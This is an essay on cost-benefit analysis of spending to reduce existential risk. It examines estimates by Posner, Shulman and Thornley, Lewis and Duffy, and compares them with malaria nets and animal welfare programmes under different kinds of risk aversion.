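Johnson shows how fragile this result is. Posner admitted that his estimate of the research benefits, $250 million a year, was arbitrary. Johnson raises it to $350 million, lowers the value of a life to $35,000, and gets a net gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling; including it would reduce the gain to about $950 million.) About three quarters of the change comes from the higher research benefits and the rest from the smaller expected loss, so the example illustrates the difficulty of valuing physics more than that of valuing lives.

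Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, agreed with Posner that all four risks deserved more effort, but thought Posner had argued for each one separately instead of applying the single consistent method he claimed to use.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley derive a 1.85% risk of global catastrophe per decade from Ord's odds. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people out of at most 9 billion, at least five ninths of humanity dies. An American with average exposure therefore has a 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%, risk of dying in one over the decade. The risk is about 1% after allowing for people who would die of something else first. They call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though the 41,000 yearly road deaths they cite imply a figure closer to eight.

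They then propose ten years of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, including prototype vaccines and protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | Up to $10 billion |
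| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

The biodefence figure doubles a five-year request in President Biden's 2023 budget. Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, and the value follows:

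0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

They chose cautious values. The $7 million per life is the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, and 7% is the highest discount rate they found in the White House's instructions to agencies. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the whole reduction in risk comes ten years later. The benefit is still 1.6 times the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, a share worth $517 billion.

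Their best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5 (to about 8). Also using the central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio above 20. At today's value of $14.2 million, it would be about 24.

The cautious result is weaker when the benefit is valued in years of life. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, a 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, only 3% more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, it is worth half as much and the package fails the test. Shulman and Thornley reasonably reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and that inflation and growth alone would have more than doubled it.

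### Which parts of the package pass

Ord, commenting on a draft, pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each part of a package and to each extra tranche of money. If the whole package only just passes, its less effective parts probably fail. We can check this by calculating how much risk each part must remove to cover its cost. On the cautious values, removing one basis point of risk is worth $64.6 billion. The table uses Ord's odds, spread evenly over the century.

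| Threat | Cost of the measures | Risk over ten years, in basis points | Reduction needed, in basis points | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $299.6 billion | 30 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 51 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 105 | 0.15 | 0.15% |

To pass the test, the nuclear and AI measures need to reduce risk only slightly. The pandemic measures, which make up 94% of the cost, need to remove nearly a sixth of the risk, so Ord's objection is a serious problem for them.

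Shulman and Thornley also have an argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on the risk of global catastrophe. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, or a 1% chance each year, so this would mean cutting the risk by a fifth. The benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, but Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million. As with the World Bank's health programme, the protection against ordinary pandemics may justify most of the spending.

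A measure is also worth less if an earlier one has already reduced the same risk. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

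Thornley replied to Ord that the main calculation combines several cautious assumptions, and that each measure would plausibly pass under more reasonable assumptions. He added the higher ratios to the paper. A government with only $3 billion to spend can avoid most of the problem by starting with the measures that have the lowest threshold for passing.

### The break-even point for $3 billion

The same method gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify spending $3 billion. If the benefit arrives in ten years, the spending must save lives worth $3 billion compounded at 7% a year over that decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 55% of Americans, or 181.5 million people.

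$3 billion × 1.07^10 = $5.9 billion

$5.9 billion / $7 million = 843 expected American lives

843 / 181.5 million = 0.0000046, or 1 in 215,000

That is 0.046 basis points. It would also prevent more than 22,000 expected deaths in other countries, which the American test leaves out. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of one basis point | Break-even for $3 billion, in basis points |
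|---|---|---|
| Cautious values: $7 million per life, 7% discount rate, benefit after ten years | $64.6 billion | 0.046 (1 in 215,000) |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $161 billion | 0.019 (1 in 540,000) |
| $14.2 million per life, 3% discount rate | $194 billion | 0.015 (1 in 650,000) |
| Cautious values, reduction spread evenly over a century | $19 billion | 0.16 (1 in 63,000) |
| Cautious values, British population and value of life | $5 billion | 0.6 (1 in 17,000) |
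| Cautious values, Posner's $50,000 per life | $460 million | 6.5 (1 in 1,500) |

Nearly all the judgement-based estimates of the cost of lowering existential risk by a basis point are below the cautious break-even of $64.6 billion. Habryka's estimate of $1 billion, for example, is about 65 times lower. The comparison is imperfect, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone and because many of the estimates cover a century. Spreading the reduction over a century lowers the value of a basis point to $19 billion, since at a 7% discount rate a death prevented in 50 years counts for a thirtieth as much as one prevented now. Habryka's estimate is still well below that value, but Cotra's upper limit of $20 billion is slightly above it.

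The British row reflects another objection from Ord. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and a lower value per life, so he reckoned that its benefit would be about 25 times smaller and the package would fail badly there. He used the central US value per life. With the $7 million from the cautious calculation, the factor is about 13, and the package still fails. Thornley suggested that smaller countries could share the cost, though Ord doubted that such agreements would be easy to reach. Even for Britain alone, a $3 billion programme would need to reduce risk by only 0.6 basis points to pass.

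### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis, a physician and biosecurity researcher, made a simpler estimate in 2018 that covers everyone alive. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, so extinction would take about 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion life-years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a relative 1%, or 1 in a million in absolute terms. Each $1 billion would then save 247,000 expected life-years, at a cost of about $4,000 per life-year.

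Lewis then replaced some of the single values with ranges and simulated the results. In the simulations, $1 billion saved an average of 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 per life-year. However, he reported a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

The two figures differ because he averaged the cost per life-year across simulations, and the simulations that save few life-years dominate that average, as they did in Sempere's mean for AI safety. Suppose half the simulations save 60,000 life-years and half save 600,000. The average is 330,000, so the programme costs $3,000 per expected life-year. But the cost per life-year is about $16,700 in the first half and $1,700 in the second, and the average of those two costs is $9,200. A government that wants to save the most life-years should use the $3,000 figure.

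Both figures are well below what rich countries pay to gain a year of life through health care, and within the range of estimates from the biosecurity survey at a 5% discount rate ($1,300 to $52,000). Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy even for someone who cares only about people who already exist, though probably not the best one.

His assumptions are also pessimistic by the standards of the field. They imply about $77 billion per basis point, and his 1% risk is far below Ord's 1 in 6. With Ord's risk and the same relative reduction, the cost would fall from $3,000 to about $180 per life-year. Even at his 1% risk, his programme passes the American test. Each $1 billion would save about 430 American lives, worth $3 billion at $7 million each, and the benefit needs no discounting because it comes in the same year.

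Someone who counts only people alive today should care more about near-term risks. The same $1 billion would save fewer years of life if it prevented an extinction ten years from now, because some of today's population would already have died and the rest would have fewer years left. However, Lewis counts only the benefit of preventing extinction, and most measures against it would also prevent smaller disasters, which are much more likely.

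### Evidence for the reduction in risk

Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1-percentage-point figure with a thought experiment, not a measurement. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours in 2025 in everything we know and differ in what we don't, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar.

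The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but provides no evidence for it. A reader who doesn't know whether the reduction is 0.1 points or 0.001 won't know how many of the imagined worlds the package saves either. If it saves 1 in 10,000, the cautious benefit falls to $65 billion and the package costs six times what it is worth.

Ord warned that analysts usually frown on speculative estimates when such a large sum depends on them. Thornley answered that even a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but nobody can check whether this estimate is unbiased, and the people who made it chose the measures because they expected them to work.

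The baseline risk of 1.85% does not enter the calculation of benefits. It only makes the 0.1-point reduction believable, because removing 0.1 of 1.85 points means removing about 5% of the risk. The superforecasters' median forecasts come to about 1.2% per decade for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.13% for extinction. Their estimate for 5 billion deaths should lie between the two, so a 0.1-point reduction would require the package to remove between 8% and nearly 80% of the risk. Near the upper end, the claim would be very hard to believe.

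Estimates of nuclear risk vary widely too. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated a 0.02% to 0.5% yearly chance of an American-Russian war growing out of a crisis like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at around 3%, below Ord's 5%. They argue that their conclusion holds as long as the risks exceed some low value.

This reply works better for $3 billion than for $400 billion. Extinction would kill every American, rather than 55% of them, so $3 billion would break even by reducing extinction risk by only about 0.026 basis points. Using the superforecasters' median estimates, that means removing about 0.5% of the extinction risk from AI over the next decade, which seems achievable. For engineered pathogens, it means removing about 20% of the extinction risk, which is a lot to expect, though counting pathogens that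 kill billions without causing extinction would lower that share.

### Small private risks and shared catastrophes

Posner's $50,000 figure weakens the case for spending more than any other entry in the break-even table. If he was right that people need almost no compensation to accept tiny risks, the value of $3 billion of prevention falls by a factor of 140, and many of the estimates for AI safety no longer pass the cost-benefit test.

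Wage studies can't settle this for a $3 billion programme, because nobody can observe how much extra pay workers demand for such a small difference in risk. The full package would lower each American's risk of dying by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the differences in risk that economists observe between jobs. A $3 billion programme that only breaks even would lower it by 1 in 390,000 over a whole decade, at a cost of $9 per American.

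Johnson nevertheless has a convincing answer to Posner. A death is equally bad whether its probability was 1 in 3 or 1 in a billion. If people demand disproportionately little compensation for tiny risks, they are reasoning badly about small numbers, and cost-benefit analysis is supposed to correct for that. Regulators already value small risks this way, as the EPA did when it counted a 1 in 170,000 reduction in risk at full value. If agencies marked down every benefit spread thinly over a large population, few national safety rules would pass.

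Johnson doesn't think the method can handle the end of the world. At $5 million per life, he gets a loss of $30 quadrillion, or $3.87 septillion if he adds every future year until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Yet American law generally awards no damages for death itself, only for survivors' losses and the suffering beforehand, so an instant extinction might cost nothing. These differences are a strong objection to treating any single figure as the true cost of extinction, but a weaker one to Shulman and Thornley's approach, which values a small change in each living person's risk, as regulators do every day.

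Shulman and Thornley think people would also pay more for protection from a shared catastrophe than for protection at work. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. The same could be said of famine after a nuclear war. Wages also don't measure what a parent would pay to protect a child, or what people would pay for their country to survive. These omissions suggest the standard value is too low, but economists have no market in which to measure by how much.

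According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, when a society faces several possible catastrophes, removing one lowers the background risk and makes society somewhat less willing to pay to remove the next. If a treaty ended the danger from climate change, asteroid defence would be worth less, even though deflecting an asteroid would be no harder. A government should therefore choose its projects together. The effect is negligible for $3 billion of spending, but it could matter for a programme that removed a large part of the total risk.

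### The overshoot argument

Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this test instead of relying on longtermism. The best-known longtermist argument holds that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, so it would be an overwhelming loss if they never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk. For example, it would justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for such measures. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it.

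They also argue that governments would lose little by funding only measures that pass the cost-benefit test. The best measures against AI and pandemic risk already pass, and the remaining ones would be less effective and would overlap with them. The main exception is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild. It would fail the test because it would save few people alive today.

For refuges, they would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. This has some precedent, since the Department of Justice once supported a rule on wheelchair access partly by considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for it. If Americans would each give $5 a year for the sake of the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, or $3 billion in under two years. People's views may also be open to change. In one survey, the share of people who judged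 extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

Ord rejects the claim that longtermist reasoning justifies excessive sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally wherever they are born and still deny that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens for foreigners. Someone who gives future people equal weight can accept the same kind of limit. Other moral views treat extinction as especially bad without counting future lives at all, for instance because it would break a partnership between generations that goes back thousands of years. Ord's proposals are modest. He would raise spending on existential risk from under 0.001% of world output to at least a hundred times its current level, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

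Ord also objects to the suggestion that it is undemocratic to spend more than voters already want to pay. Elected leaders sometimes persuade people to support a moral cause and then to pay for it, and he gives the ending of slavery as an example. He suspects that voters find cost-benefit analysis boring, even though it persuades civil servants.

Thornley largely conceded the philosophical point, agreeing that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot and that advocates may use them to win support for measures that pass the test. He still objects that a government can't use those arguments to work out how much a programme must reduce risk for each $1 billion it costs. Ord's 1% of world output is a judgement about a total budget, so an official can't use it to decide which of two $3 billion proposals to accept. The cost-benefit test does give such a threshold, 0.046 basis points on the cautious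 values, although the official must still guess whether a proposal meets it.

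## Comparison with malaria nets and animal welfare

An American agency can approve a programme that costs $7 million for each death it prevents. Some charities working in poor countries save lives for around $5,000 each, so a private donor who paid $7 million to save one life could have saved about 1,400 instead. A donor therefore needs far more risk reduction per dollar than a government does to justify spending on existential risk.

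The best-known estimates of what it costs to save a life come from GiveWell, an American organisation that searches for the most cost-effective charities. The costs in this table are from its *Our Top Charities*. The last column shows how much extinction risk $3 billion would have to remove to save as many people now alive as the same sum would if given to each charity.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $3 billion | Matching reduction, in basis points |
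|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 857,000 | 1.07 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 750,000 | 0.94 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 | 667,000 | 0.83 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 545,000 | 0.68 |

### The donor's break-even point

At about $5,000 per life, $3 billion spent on malaria nets would save 600,000 people. One basis point of extinction risk represents 800,000 expected deaths, so spending the same money on extinction risk would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the risk by 0.75 basis points, or one basis point per $4 billion. That reduction is about 29 times what the American government test requires for extinction. The gap would be 1,400 times if the government counted everyone at stake, rather than only the 4% who are American, and didn't apply a discount rate that halves the benefit.

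Most of the judgement-based estimates still pass. Habryka's $1 billion per basis point is $1,250 per life saved, a quarter of what it costs to save one through GiveWell's charities. Cotra's upper limit of $20 billion per basis point is five times too expensive. Shulman and Thornley's package of government measures also fails, even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, their best estimate. It would then prevent 25 million expected deaths for $400 billion, or $16,000 each, which is an excellent price for the American government but three times what a donor would pay through GiveWell's charities.

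The threshold is higher when we compare years of life instead of lives, because malaria mostly kills children under five. If a child who survives gains 60 years, $5,000 per life is about $83 per life-year. On Lewis's figures, extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person now alive, so $3 billion would have to reduce extinction risk by 1.4 basis points to match malaria nets. Lewis reported a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year for his own programme, about 110 times the $83 for malaria. His average of 330,000 life-years saved per $1 billion implies a lower cost of $3,000 per life-year, but that is still 36 times the malaria figure.

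The health charities could not absorb $3 billion at these prices either. GiveWell's costs are averages for grants it made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. In March 2024 it paid for malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and about $6,500 in Togo. It funds the best opportunities first and expects the cost to rise quickly if donations do. From 2009 to 2024 it directed $1.45 billion to its current top charities. The $303 million it directed to other programmes in 2025 was 71% of that year's total, which was therefore about $427 million. At that rate, $3 billion is about seven years of giving. If the extra money pushed the average cost to $10,000 per life, the break-even point would fall to under 0.4 basis points.

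GiveWell has also tried to account for governments spending less on something when a charity funds it, which few of the estimates for existential risk do. GiveWell's figures are uncertain, but many trials support them, and they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100, while the estimates for existential risk could easily be off by that much.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, has put the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk at $125 to $1,250, which would be much cheaper than malaria nets. But this range equals Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion per basis point divided by 800,000 lives, so it is not independent support for Zhang's judgement.

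### Duffy's twelve scenarios

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested whether existential risk projects beat other charities even without counting benefits in the distant future. She valued everyone who lives within the next 120 to 180 years equally and gave no value to anyone later. Her hypothetical grandchildren's lives would end at the lower limit, and her great-great-grandchildren's at the upper. She assumed that population and quality of life stay near today's levels or rise slightly.

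Her model covers a $100 million project and has four parameters: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of a bad effect relative to a good one, and the basis points of risk removed per $1 billion if the effect is good. A separate part of the model adds the benefit of averting smaller catastrophes. The table shows her twelve scenarios, with the benefit in life-years adjusted for health. On the same scale, malaria nets produce 19 life-years per $1,000.

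| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Bad effect relative to good | Basis points per $1 billion, if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Life-years per $1,000 | Duffy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 | Extremely plausible |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 | Extremely plausible |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 | Plausible |
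| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 | Plausible |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 | Plausible |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 | Possible |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 | Possible |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 | Possible |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 | Possible |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 | Implausible |
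| 11 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 | Implausible |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 | Implausible |

Scenario 8 shows how the parameters combine. Taking the middle of each range, a good effect removes 10 basis points per $1 billion, and a bad effect adds 0.35 times as much:

0.9 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 0.35 × 10) = 3.5 basis points per $1 billion

The ratings count how many assumptions favour the project, so they reflect Duffy's judgement and not any record of past projects.

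A project that removes about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one per $670 million, does ten times as much good as malaria nets. Duffy treats anything less than a tenfold difference as too close to call, which is sensible given the inputs. By that standard, the three most cautious scenarios are level with nets, scenarios 4 and 5 are at the boundary, and scenarios 6 to 9 do 20 to 44 times as much good. None of the scenarios has an expected reduction between 7.2 and 55 basis points per $1 billion, although several of the judgement-based estimates fall in that range. Sempere's median for AI safety, $27 million per basis point, equals 37 basis points per $1 billion, or more than 200 times the value of nets.

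Her results imply that each basis point is worth about 120 million life-years, roughly 8 billion people times 150 years times 0.0001. The figure is 26 million if only people now alive are counted, so including a few more generations makes existential risk projects look four or five times better. Her figure for nets is also generous. At 19 life-years per $1,000, the $5,500 that GiveWell estimates it costs to save a child's life would buy 105 life-years. That is far more than one child's life, so nets would have to do a great deal of good besides preventing deaths. Without that extra benefit, the projects' lead over nets would be nearly twice as large.

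### Hens and shrimp

Duffy also considered three ways of helping farmed animals: campaigning for companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, stunning shrimp before slaughter so that they don't die slowly in ice, and reducing harmful ammonia in the water of shrimp farms. The ammonia programme is hypothetical, and she assigned it roughly the same costs and chances of success as stunning.

To compare these programmes with saving people, Duffy needed a "welfare range" for each animal, meaning how much better or worse its life can feel relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' own research suggests average welfare ranges of 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp, if they are sentient. Duffy gave hens about a 90% chance of being sentient and shrimp 40%. Her low alternatives for the welfare ranges are 0.01–0.04 for hens and 0.001–0.01 for shrimp.

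| Programme | Life-years per $1,000, high animal weights | Life-years per $1,000, low animal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp | 38 | 0.5 |

With the high weights, the hen campaigns and the ammonia programme do more good per dollar than any existential risk project that Duffy considers at least possible. With the low weights, the hen campaigns still beat her two most cautious scenarios, but the ammonia programme does only as much good per dollar as malaria nets.

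The low weights don't cover every reasonable view. A reader of Rethink Priorities' later work on comparing causes pointed out that a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, and thought welfare might reasonably be proportional to neuron count. If so, the ammonia programme would be about 2,300 times worse than nets instead of 77 times as good. Data on costs couldn't settle a disagreement that large. The case for hens is firmer, because they are much more likely than shrimp to be sentient and the campaigns have already changed how companies buy eggs.

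Duffy's comparison is also inconsistent. She counts animals when she values the hen campaigns but not when she values human survival, even though the people who survive will go on farming animals. A reader of her study estimated that farmed animals' suffering is 4.64 times as large as all human happiness. If that were right and farming never changed, preventing extinction would do harm over her time horizon. The estimate depends on the same disputed welfare ranges, and few donors would accept the conclusion, but a donor who uses high animal weights to favour the hen campaigns also has to use them when valuing human survival.

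### Three kinds of caution

So far the comparison has used averages. Suppose a donor can choose between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The safer option saves 9.9 people on average, and the gamble saves 12. Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, uses this choice to distinguish three kinds of risk aversion.

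A donor may refuse the gamble because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Donors who are averse to making no difference are even more averse to doing harm. A donor who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes might accept the gamble even if it could save only 900 people, because 900 deaths would be so bad. An ambiguity-averse donor may doubt that the chance is really 1% and want to give more weight to the pessimistic estimates.

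The next table shows how each kind of caution changes the results. Duffy publishes rounded logarithms, so the converted figures are approximate. The first column is in life-years. The other columns contain scores that are comparable only within a column, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. In the ambiguity column, a project gets credit for changing the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened.

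| Option | No caution | Mild aversion to no difference or harm | Stronger ambiguity aversion | Moderate aversion to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Hen campaigns, high weights | 1,132 | 790 | 630 | 1,260 |
| Hen campaigns, low weights | 73 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Scenario 4 (90% chance an effect is good) | 188 | 2 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 7 (90% chance an effect is good) | 844 | −16 | 630 | 130 |
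| Scenario 8 (45% chance of backfiring) | 422 | −130 | 160 | 60 |
| Scenario 9 (20% chance of any effect, 45% chance of backfiring) | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |

### Why mild caution rules out so many projects

Every project with a 45% chance of backfiring if it has any effect falls below zero in the second column. This is because the donor counts a success only if the project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and $100 million has a tiny chance of doing that.

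In the companion report, Duffy describes the strength of this aversion by asking what chance of saving 1,000 people a donor would need before giving up the certainty of saving 10. A donor who considers only the expected number of lives saved needs a 1% chance. One who needs 3% is only slightly cautious, yet would reject every existential risk project in that report.

A simple rule illustrates how this happens. Suppose the donor treats a probability p of the best outcome as if it were p^1.31, which turns 3% into about 1%. The same rule makes a small probability of the worst outcome count about 1.31 times as much. In scenario 8, a successful $100 million project removes one basis point:

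chance of preventing a catastrophe = 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, which counts as about 0.000002

chance of causing one = 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.000035 = 0.000014, which counts as about 0.000018

The project is three and a half times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, but after the weighting, the possible harm counts about eight times as much as the possible benefit. The weighting hardly changes the value of malaria nets, because a large distribution is almost certain to save someone.

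Duffy also tried a method that weights each harm by its size instead of its rank. The projects with a 45% chance of backfiring still had negative value, while scenario 7 was positive, at about six times the value of nets. On the ranking method, scenario 7 is slightly negative even though scenario 4, with the same chances of success and failure, is slightly positive. Both results are too close to zero to support strong conclusions.

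Aversion to achieving nothing can also change rankings among health charities. Duffy's companion report compares malaria nets with lobbying for road safety laws, which has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same average benefit as nets. Low to moderate aversion cuts the value of the lobbying by at least half.

### Whether a donor should be this cautious

A donor who cares about the people at risk has little reason to mind whose money saves them. Suppose 10,000 donors could each fund a project with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one success would be enough. If they all refuse because their own project would almost certainly fail, they give up a 63% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

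The result can also depend on the size of the gift. Under the rule above, the benefit and harm of scenario 7 almost cancel at $100 million. If the project could grow to $3 billion and its effects grew in proportion, the benefit would count three times as much as the harm, because the rule shrinks larger probabilities less. It would be odd for thirty identical grants to be valuable as a group if each has almost no value when assessed separately.

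*Better difference-making views* raises the further objection that this kind of caution may favour doing nothing in almost every case. Any action might, through a long chain of accidents, cause a tornado, and it is just as likely to prevent one. Someone who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it will see these equal chances as a reason not to act. The same reasoning applies to malaria nets, so a donor who wants to keep funding them has to set such remote effects aside.

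Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend, because the estimates are poor and funders tend to pick projects whose benefits they have overestimated. Even at the stronger level of aversion, scenario 4 is still about eight times as good as nets and scenario 7 about 40 times. The projects whose value becomes negative have only a 20% chance of any effect and a 45% chance that the effect is bad. The main question for a donor is therefore how likely a project is to backfire. Rethink Priorities' default for AI projects is 30%, which is between Duffy's 10% and 45%.

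Duffy's table shows that aversion to the worst outcomes lowers the value of existential risk work relative to nets, contrary to her statement that it raises the value relative to other causes. Scenario 4 goes from ten times as good as nets to only slightly better, and scenario 7 from 44 times as good to about six. The hen campaigns do well under this attitude because widespread animal suffering is one of the bad outcomes in the model.

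*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each justify splitting money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. With $3 billion, diminishing returns are already a good reason to split it.

### What the study leaves out

Duffy did not model diminishing returns, so extending her results from $100 million to $3 billion assumes there are thirty more projects just as good. The doubling model for AI safety gives a rough correction. If other donors spend $5 billion over the same five years, an extra $3 billion reduces risk at a cost of $120 million per basis point on Ord's odds and $3.1 billion on the superforecasters'. On Duffy's scale, this makes the spending about 50 times as cost-effective as nets on Ord's odds and twice as cost-effective on the superforecasters'. Counting only people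 now alive, at $5,000 per life, these ratios fall to 33 and 1.3. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' odds therefore has no clear reason to prefer AI safety to nets on these grounds.

Some of her other assumptions favour existential risk projects. In all twelve scenarios, the projects reduce risk on average, a bad effect is never larger than a good one, and $100 million has at least a 20% chance of changing the risk. If harm had outweighed benefit in a scenario, the projects would have ranked below nets even without risk aversion. Others favour health and animal programmes. She assumed that these do little harm and that cage-free campaigns are only 20% to 60% less cost-effective than in 2019. She acknowledges that many of the parameters for every cause are guesses.

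### The cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities has since built a larger model that does include diminishing returns. In May 2026 it launched a fund that uses this model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The first round distributed more than $700,000, according to *Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities 2026).

The model simulates what each charitable fund achieves in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. It then scores the funds under several "worldviews", each of which combines moral weights for people and animals, weights for each period, and an attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model allocates an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score as it receives money.

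In a worked example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the first $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, under a worldview that judges funds by their average outcomes, ignores animals and gives some weight to the far future. With $100 million, a nuclear fund receives $40 million because of diminishing returns. If the only change to the worldview is to discount the most optimistic 2.5% of simulated outcomes, the whole $10 million goes to GiveWell. GiveWell's score barely changes, from 20,024 to 19,796, but the scores of the biosecurity, nuclear and AI funds turn negative because their positive averages depended on a small number of extremely good outcomes.

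The AI fund's score changes most, falling from 1.1 × 10^30 to −2.7 × 10^31, so the harm in the remaining outcomes is about 25 times as large as the original average benefit. The positive average was therefore a small difference between very large benefits and very large harms, and a modest error in either could reverse it. The 2.5% cut-off is also a judgement call, as Rethink Priorities admits, and a different one would produce different results.

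A donor who is unsure which worldview is right can divide the money according to their confidence in each. In one example, the donor has 40% confidence in a worldview that values animals, 45% in one that values the far future, and 15% in a sceptical one focused on human health. The model then gives 40% of the money to animal charities, 45% to biosecurity and nuclear work, and 15% to GiveWell. This split reproduces the donor's starting confidence, so it is not evidence about which cause does more good. If the model instead averages the worldviews' scores, the worldview with the largest numbers determines the result. In another example, a 20% chance that the far-future worldview is right is enough for all the money to go to biosecurity.

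A budget of $3 billion is fifteen times the amount assumed in the fund's allocation. The model lowers each fund's effectiveness as it receives more money, but it doesn't distinguish between projects that become less likely to work and projects that become more likely to backfire. This distinction matters little for malaria nets, but it could determine whether the last $1 billion spent on AI or biosecurity research on a tight schedule does any good.

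## What counting future generations adds

The comparisons with malaria nets mostly count people now alive, or a few generations after them. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. If those lives count equally, each basis point of risk reduction is worth more, but how much more depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how many people would live in that time. Published estimates of the number of future lives range from about 20 billion to 10^52.

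### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 life-years, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. He then considers lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a ten-thousandth of a basis point:

0.00000001 × 10^16 = 100 million expected lives

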